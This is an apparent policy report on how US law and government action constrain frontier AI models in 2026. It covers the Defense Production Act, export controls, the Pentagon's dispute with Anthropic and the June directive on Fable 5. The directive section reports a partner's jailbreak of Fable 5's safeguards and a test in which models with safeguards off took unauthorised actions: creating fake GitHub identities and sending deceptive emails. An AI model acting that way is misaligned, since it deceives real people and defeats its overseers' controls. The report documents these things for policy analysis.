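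Most of the main results still lacked a computer check in late November, when Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, perhaps serious ones. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. He warned that mathematicians would take time to accept the results.

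Finding mathematicians willing to read the solutions may take longer than finding errors in them. One mathematician found even the 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that another tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told a colleague that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Opinions of the writing varied, and one reader thought the manuscripts he saw cited other people's work better than before. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the advisory group called publication the start of a process and said people needed time to understand the work and fit it into existing knowledge.

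If an expert needs two weeks to read each manuscript properly, reading all 722 would take about 30 working years. One copy of the model, at three hours per manuscript, could produce them in about 90 days. If people have to understand a discovery before they can use it, A in the delay formula isn't quite zero even where no official is involved.

People don't always have to understand a proof before relying on its result. A programmer can run a new algorithm on test data and see whether it is faster without following the proof that explains why. Lean can also establish that a theorem is true before anyone has understood it, although people still have to check that the formal statement means what its author says. Such discoveries could therefore spread while mathematicians are still working through the rest.

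Better models may also write more clearly and make fewer mistakes. For now, AI models create a lot of work for human reviewers because they can produce so much so easily. In an earlier test called First Proof, they together solved about eight research problems but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", as the mathematician Daniel Litt put it in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

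### Have societies refused gains this large before?

The main objection is that societies have given up valuable technologies for decades and could do so again. AI Impacts calls these cases "resisted technological temptations" and lists nuclear power among them. It also mentions geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Geoengineering isn't explicitly illegal, but opposition from scientists and activists has been enough to prevent even research. This suggests that science doesn't always go ahead where the law allows it.

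Nuclear power is the most direct comparison. No country has relaxed its nuclear rules, built very cheap reactors and taken industry from its rivals, though some country should have if competition always defeated strict rules. One explanation is that delay doesn't hurt the people who make the rules. An official may lose their career by approving a reactor that later fails, but loses nothing by asking for two more years of studies. Larger potential gains make companies more eager to build but don't change the official's incentives unless voters or ministers intervene.

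People also dispute how much cheaper nuclear electricity would have been under sensible rules. If it would have been ten times cheaper than the alternatives, its history shows that institutions can block an enormous benefit. If it would have been only slightly cheaper than gas, societies gave up much less, and nuclear power is a poor guide to how they would treat a superhuman scientific AI.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that AI regulation will probably look more like nuclear arms control than like the regulation of nuclear energy. AI promises far more economic value than reactors do, and possibly an overwhelming military advantage, so states will want it as badly as some wanted the bomb. Arms control agreements haven't stopped nuclear weapons from spreading.

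The comparison with arms control supports the view that several countries will end up with advanced AI. It is much weaker evidence that the public will benefit quickly, because every state that acquired nuclear weapons kept them under tight government control. The comparison also applies more to the AI system than to its products. Fear of falling behind a rival gives a government a reason to let its laboratories use a superhuman scientific AI, but no special reason to approve a heart drug sooner.

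Erdil and Besiroglu leave open whether regulatory delays shrink as technologies become more valuable, and suggest that the relationship might follow a power law. For example, if regulation delays a technology of ordinary value by 20 years, and delay is inversely proportional to the square root of value, a technology worth a hundred times as much would be delayed by 2 years. If delay is instead inversely proportional to the tenth root, it would still be more than 12 years. Nobody has established which is closer to the truth, and few past technologies have been valuable enough to test it.

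## Legal powers to seize, compel or block an AI system

Congress has never passed a law for taking over or shutting down an AI model. A president who wanted to contain a superhuman scientific AI in 2026 would have to rely on laws Congress wrote for munitions plants, arms exports, foreign sanctions and military purchasing. These laws would probably let the president cut off foreign users within a day, bar the developer from military work and put the government's orders ahead of other customers'. They would provide no clear way to take the model's weights or forbid Americans to use it.

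### Compelling a company to serve the government

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to keep industry supplying the Korean War. Title I lets the president require a company to accept contracts that he considers necessary or appropriate for the national defence, and to perform them before its other work. He doesn't have to declare an emergency, and the act defines national defence broadly enough to include energy and critical infrastructure. The government pays for what it orders. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

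Suppose a developer can run a million copies of a scientific AI, and the Pentagon places a priority order for 900,000 of them to work on missile defence. Researchers looking for heart drugs would have to share the other 100,000, even though no official had banned anything. Before the government could issue an order that effectively rationed AI among civilians, the president would have to formally find that the supply was scarce, critical and essential to defence.

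The Defense Production Act is weakest when the government wants something the company doesn't sell. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that a model without usage limits is a different product, or that the limits are part of its regular terms. If the limits existed only in the contract, the government could fairly reply that it was ordering the same model. The government would have a much weaker case for making a company retrain a model to do things it now refuses. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

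The DPA also lets the president demand information he needs to administer the act, including records and sworn testimony. President Biden used this power in a 2023 order that made developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. The Trump administration revoked that order before any court had ruled on whether the DPA authorised it. A developer could object that regular reports on AI safety have little to do with administering a law about production. An information demand is the best existing tool for discovering a system that a company uses only in-house, though it can't stop the system from running.

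The original DPA let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A provision of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still allows the president to take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for certain military goods. Congress wrote the provision for factories and mines, and to use it on a data centre the government would have to persuade a court that the centre produces "articles or materials" for the armed forces.

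### Blocking foreign access

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that have military uses. The department can tell a single company by letter that a named product now needs a licence, without first issuing a public rule or holding a hearing. It sent Nvidia such letters about AI chips in 2022 and 2025. Under its rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

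In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed permission to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 or to give foreign nationals anywhere access to them, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

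The directive left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone rather than sort its customers by nationality. An export control can therefore shut down a model in the United States if the developer can't tell which users are American. A developer that had already checked its customers' nationality could keep serving Americans, so the next directive may have a smaller effect.

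Using a model over the internet may not count as an export. Anthropic would be sending software across the border if it sent a model's weights to Toronto, but when a chemist there asks the model about a molecule, only the question and answer cross. The Commerce Department's earlier guidance on cloud computing treated renting out computing power as a service rather than an export. Some answers might contain controlled technology, such as part of a weapon design, but that would be a reason to control those answers rather than the whole model. The export rules also exempt most published software, so they largely don't cover open-weight models.

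Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge a federal agency's reasoning. A company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the agency's authority, but it can't ask a judge to strike the order down merely because the agency reasoned badly.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most US sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president can then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. For example, he could forbid a developer to sell Chinese companies access to its models, or forbid American data centres to run models for them.

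IEEPA is poorly suited to a purely domestic threat, such as an American company losing control of its own model. It lets the president confiscate property only from foreigners involved in hostilities or attacks against the United States. It also exempts "information or informational materials", which is partly why two federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A company whose scientific AI produces papers and proofs would have a similar defence. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA didn't authorise Trump's tariffs, so the president can't count on the courts to read it broadly.

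### Seizing the system, with or without payment

The leading case on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three, 55 days after the order. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947.

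Courts usually apply the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action defies Congress's will. A president who seized an AI company could argue that Congress has been silent about AI. The company would reply that Congress let the general power to requisition property lapse and attached conditions to the powers that remain. The company would probably win. A frightening enough emergency might sway some judges, but Truman lost despite a war and a threatened steel shortage.

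A court order to return seized property would help an AI company less than it helped the steel companies, which got their mills back. Officials who held a data centre for 55 days could copy the model's weights and question the model about weapons. A court could order them to delete the copy, but they would still know what the model had told them.

Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation", usually the market value. The president also needs a statute that allows the taking, and the general federal statutes deal mostly with land. Another statute lets the government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission and leaves the owner to sue for payment, but developers protect their AI models' weights mainly by keeping them secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*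 (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, so the government would probably owe compensation for taking weights.

Taking over OpenAI alone would have cost about $852 billion at its March valuation. Taking a copy of one model and leaving the company in business might cost much less, but nobody has established how to value the company's loss.

### Is a model speech?

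AI developers can also invoke the First Amendment, as cryptographers did in the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, had to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence before he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that the First Amendment protects code as speech, as the news outlet SAN recounts. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive export list.

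In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that export restrictions on publishing encryption code were unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before those judges could rule, and the case later ended on a technicality. *Bernstein* is famous but has little binding force, because a withdrawn opinion isn't precedent and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it didn't decide whether the export rules were valid.

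Extending *Bernstein* from source code to model weights requires a further argument, because programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, whereas nobody reads the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. According to SAN, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that distributing weights doesn't automatically deserve First Amendment protection, unlike publishing the research papers and readable code behind them. Even when code counts as speech, courts have let the government regulate what the code does, as the Second Circuit did in 2001 with a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

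The First Amendment would probably protect a superhuman scientific AI's findings better than its weights. Publishing the structure of a molecule is ordinary communication between people, whatever tool suggested the structure. So a government might lawfully stop a company from sending the weights abroad but not from publishing the proofs the model found. The exceptions are older laws on secret inventions and nuclear information, which concern findings rather than models.

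### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most thorough test of these powers so far began with a dispute over contract terms. This account relies mainly on Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which were purely contractual.

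In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had never addressed. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

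Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since using the DPA would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

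Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some agencies, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the act can force a developer to remove limits on how its AI is used.

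The formal designation followed on 3 March under two procurement laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers instead to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" what the government buys. Neither law lets the government take a model or stop the public from using it. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, the Pentagon's negotiator wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

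The designation and Trump's order quickly led more than a hundred corporate customers to contact Anthropic with worries, and the company feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude. Officials can therefore slow some research without restricting a model's use outside government.

### What the courts decided

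Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation 17 days later, on 26 March. The government appealed, but the Ninth Circuit put the appeal on hold at both sides' request.

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

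In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company due process by giving no notice before acting. She also found that the designation didn't fit section 3252, because a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is very different from an adversary who might secretly sabotage a system. Hegseth had also skipped required steps, including any real discussion of milder measures. The government conceded that no statute supported his ban on commercial dealings. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

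On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority didn't dispute Lin's reading of section 3252 but held that section 4713 covers "any person" and requires no hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even though the company couldn't alter the model once the Pentagon had installed it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought section 4713 also required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

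The courts drew opposite conclusions from much of the same evidence. The D.C. Circuit relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and on Anthropic's reported objection to a military operation. Lin noted that the researchers had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation. She thought the government had acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The majority also excused the lack of notice as harmless, which Lin had declined to do.

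On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or all its active judges. It argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November, the government opposed a full-court rehearing, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, whose summary was last updated in mid-November,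 listed the case as still open.

Lin's permanent injunction still protects Anthropic from the section 3252 designation, but the section 4713 designation remains in force, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The government therefore needed to win only one of the two cases to keep Claude out of defence contracts. If the ruling stands, a developer whose scientific AI refused to help design weapons could lose its military business even if its intentions were good.

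Lin's First Amendment ruling gives developers limited protection. It concerns punishment for criticism, so it doesn't establish that Claude's weights or answers are Anthropic's speech. Trump and Hegseth also announced their hostility on social media, which made their motives easy to prove. A more careful administration could restrict a model, give security reasons and say nothing about the company's opinions.

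### The lawsuit over the June export directive

Anthropic didn't challenge the June export directive in court, but its customer Legion, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June, 11 days after losing access to Fable 5. Some of Legion's developers were Canadians working in Canada. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court in Washington to set the directive aside, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Legion disputed what the export-control law covers but made no First Amendment claim, so the case wouldn't have settled the question that *Bernstein* left open.

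The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Legion had dropped its suit by 7 July (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No judge ruled on whether the directive was lawful, and the government remains free to issue another like it.

The directive lasted 18 days. The Pentagon case moved quickly, yet Anthropic needed 17 days after suing to win a temporary order and more than five months to win a final judgment. A government may therefore never have to defend a short restriction in court. A superhuman scientific AI would probably give officials reasons to keep a restriction longer, and they would then have to defend it.

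### Which powers are fastest, and which would survive

The table lists the powers from fastest to slowest and ranks their chances in court, with 1 the best. The rankings are judgments, because courts have so far tested only the supply-chain laws against an AI developer.

| Power | Time to take effect | Court rank | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Hours | 2 | Strong for weights sent abroad, uncertain for online access |
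| Supply-chain designation | Days, plus up to six months to remove existing products | 3 | Upheld under section 4713, with a rehearing request pending; struck down under section 3252 |
| IEEPA order | Days to weeks | 5 | Strong against foreign buyers, weak against a developer's domestic business |
| DPA priority order | Weeks | 4 | Fairly strong for an existing service, weak for a retrained model |
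| DPA information demand | Weeks to months | 1 | Probably lawful if officials tie it to defence production |
| Seizure or eminent domain | Months, if Congress has to pass a law first | 6 | Very weak without a statute, strong with one and fair payment |

The powers that work quickly mostly block access to an AI system, while those that would let the government control it are slow or legally doubtful. A president who had to act within a week would probably start with an export-control letter and hope that the company shut the model down for everyone, as Anthropic did. To take the weights and direct the research himself, he would need Congress to act or the developer to cooperate.

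A cooperative developer may be easier to find. SAN reports that in June OpenAI agreed to let the government approve the first customers for GPT-5.6 one by one, although Altman told his staff he didn't want to work that way in the long term. If a company consents, the question of whether the government could have forced it may never reach a court.

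## How the United States restricted frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government limited access to three new American models. It restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through an export-control letter and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing.

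### Mythos and the executive order

Anthropic itself imposed the year's first restriction on a leading model. At the start of April it limited Claude Mythos to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for strengthening software against AI cyberattacks. The partners included Apple and Nvidia, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. In the spring the White House refused to let Anthropic widen access, which made the company's voluntary limit partly a government restriction.

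Mythos also led the White House to reconsider its approach to AI. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order, and an early draft would have made review before release mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump was due to sign a later, voluntary version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. That version gave officials up to 90 days of access to a model, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, allows 30 days. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war", because the rest of the order was practically the same.

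The order's preamble gives two reasons for acting. Advanced AI makes the country stronger but also raises new national security problems, and the government wants defenders, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to have the best tools early. Under the Federal Register text, a developer can ask whether a model still in development passes the National Security Agency's classified threshold, lend the model to the government, and then choose with officials which "trusted partners" get it next.

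The 30 days come before the release to those partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does. If officials used all 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for two weeks, the public would wait 44 days, although some of that time would overlap with tests the company would have run anyway.

The administration probably gave up little power by disclaiming mandatory licensing in the order. Just Security argues that creating a licensing system lawfully would have required either an existing statute, which the order doesn't rely on, or a new one from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out weaknesses in the voluntary approach: developers can decline to take part, the review may be too short to find the dangers, and a federal store of sensitive details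 about models could attract hackers. The order also provided no new funding.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who already had the earlier Mythos, while Fable 5 was available to everyone, Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Fable 5 was a Mythos-class model with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

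The Commerce Department's letter arrived three days later. Its restriction on foreign nationals covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, as it explained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Gold later reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government said a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards that would give users the abilities of Mythos. If this was right, officials had good reason to worry, because Anthropic itself had thought Mythos too dangerous for general release in April, and Fable 5 without working safeguards would have been much the same.

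Anthropic disputed the facts, saying that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the demonstration had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that somebody would probably find one eventually, since no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, nobody could release a frontier model.

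The company wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because the letter was private and the main evidence is a demonstration they haven't seen. Later tests give the government's position some support. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that in July the AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI models against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and turned off key safeguards, so the tests show what a complete jailbreak might expose, but not whether the jailbreak Amazon found was close to complete.

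The administration had also weakened its own legal position in May 2025, when the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have created an export-control category for model weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes the rescission and calls the remaining export rules a strained fit.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations the government had approved. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the key was reassuring the White House about how easily bad actors could get round the safeguards. Anthropic also got the restrictions lifted partly by making commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that it had promised to "proactively deter and address" security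 risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

### GPT-5.6

The White House, rather than the Commerce Department, asked OpenAI to let the government approve GPT-5.6's first customers, but did not order it to. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* quotes a source who said both sides considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI agreed because it saw this as a path to a public launch while no federal framework existed. A White House official described the arrangement as collaboration on "shared approaches".

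OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June. Altman instead announced the limited preview that day, calling it "bad news", and OpenAI publicly repeated his objection to making the process permanent. The administration gave what Axios called "the green light" on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

OpenAI agreed within two weeks of Anthropic switching off its best models. The shutdown had shown OpenAI what the government might do if it refused, though nobody can know whether it would have agreed otherwise. The two cases also left companies unsure which part of the government was in charge. Brad Carson, who heads a political action committee that favours AI safety rules, called the approach to Fable 5 "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless", though he thinks the government can legitimately recall a dangerous model. The intelligence firm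 Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline but wouldn't say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already sent in edits to a draft, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Politico. On 4 August officials went through the text with a group of companies and said they would not publish it but would hold a public event to promote it, according to Semafor.

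Outsiders know about the framework mainly from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. The order's classified test is about hacking, but a "national security risk" could also include skill at designing biological viruses. If the leaks are accurate, officials could probably ask to review a superhuman scientific AI without changing the order or the framework.

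The framework excludes open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most, and says that nothing in it restricts them after release. Some American developers of open models are unhappy with the exclusion because customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies they were considering such an extension.

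The most important leaked term for scientific work would give "employees" limited access to a model during the 30-day review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff, though it might mean officials handling the government's copy. If Nolan is right, a review could interrupt the developer's research as well as postpone the release. A company using a superhuman scientific AI in-house might have to stop most of its experiments for a month. If the term applies only to officials, the research could continue.

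The government has a sensible reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train its model to do well on them, but that reason doesn't justify hiding which models qualify or who the trusted partners are. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter AI rules, compared the framework to a rulebook that only the companies had read. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to run the reviews in the open. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable approach". A coalition from both left and right also wanted the text published (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). On 13 October the framework was still unpublished, and it was unclear whether developers under review could share models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

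This secrecy makes it hard to tell what review GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI began giving the model to selected organisations on 3 September, exactly 30 days after the White House meeting, so there was just time for a full review under the finished framework. But the order allows nondisclosure terms for such reviews, and neither the timing nor the staged launch proves that one took place. OpenAI had its own reason to stage the launch, because it had rated Astra's hacking ability "critical" under its safety policy.

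### Self-policing

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump said the companies "understand that they have to self-police" and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

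In the one-page Accord, each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. The controls are supposed to cover biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, so the Accord covers more of science than the June order did. But it is voluntary, and it says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

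Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), they are to consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about early February 2027. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), by mid-October the Force was telling AI companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

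In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI cases, work with the Force and write guidance on prosecutions, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors usually act after a crime, so if the administration plans to rely on them, it will punish misuse more than it approves models in advance.

On 3 December members of the Force met the six companies to set deadlines. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. TNOnline's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* adds that they will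 coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. In early December it was too soon to say whether the companies would meet these deadlines.

### How long the delays lasted

The table separates the government's delays from the companies' own. Each delay is the number of days from when customers lost access, or from the developer's planned release date, until general access began.

| Model | Delay in days | Who caused it | Who kept access | Training |
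|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos (April) | About 60–70, until Fable 5 came out | Anthropic, and later the White House as well | Selected partners | Not restricted |
| Fable 5 | 19 | Commerce Department for foreigners; Anthropic extended the cut-off to everyone in order to comply | No customers | Not restricted, but foreign staff lost access to the model |
| Mythos 5 | 14 for the first approved organisations, up to 19 for other partners | Same as Fable 5 | No customers until 26 June | Same as Fable 5 |
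| GPT-5.6 | 13 | White House, with OpenAI's agreement | Partners approved by the government | Not restricted |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | OpenAI staged the launch; the government's part is unclear | Selected organisations first | OpenAI paused some training itself in August |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date when announced | OpenAI | No public users | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September |

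Developers imposed the longest known delays themselves. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for about two months, and on 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The only pauses in training were also voluntary. None of the government's measures required a company to stop building better models, and Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June intended to give national security staff broad access to the most advanced ones.

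When the government did act, it acted quickly. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter three days after Fable 5's launch and complied the same day. Fable 5 was then unavailable for 19 days. A delay that long would hardly matter for a drug that needs years of trials, but it could matter a great deal to a company repairing flaws in its software.

All the known government restrictions on these models were over hacking. No official is known to have held back a model because it was too good at chemistry or mathematics. The nearest exception involved recent AI discoveries about cryptography. At the December meeting, officials repeated their assessment that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The concern was still computer security, and the government didn't restrict a model.

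The developers have already restricted some scientific uses, however. Fable 5 passes certain biology questions to Opus 4.8, a different model, instead of answering them. This safeguard was in place at release and has no end date, so it could hinder a biologist more than the June directive did. A superhuman scientific AI would make the problem worse, because knowledge that helps design a vaccine can also help design a weapon. Officials lifted the June restrictions after Anthropic reassured them about its safeguards. With a scientific AI, safeguards strong enough to reassure them might block much of the research that makes the system valuable.

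### Is it "de facto licensing"?

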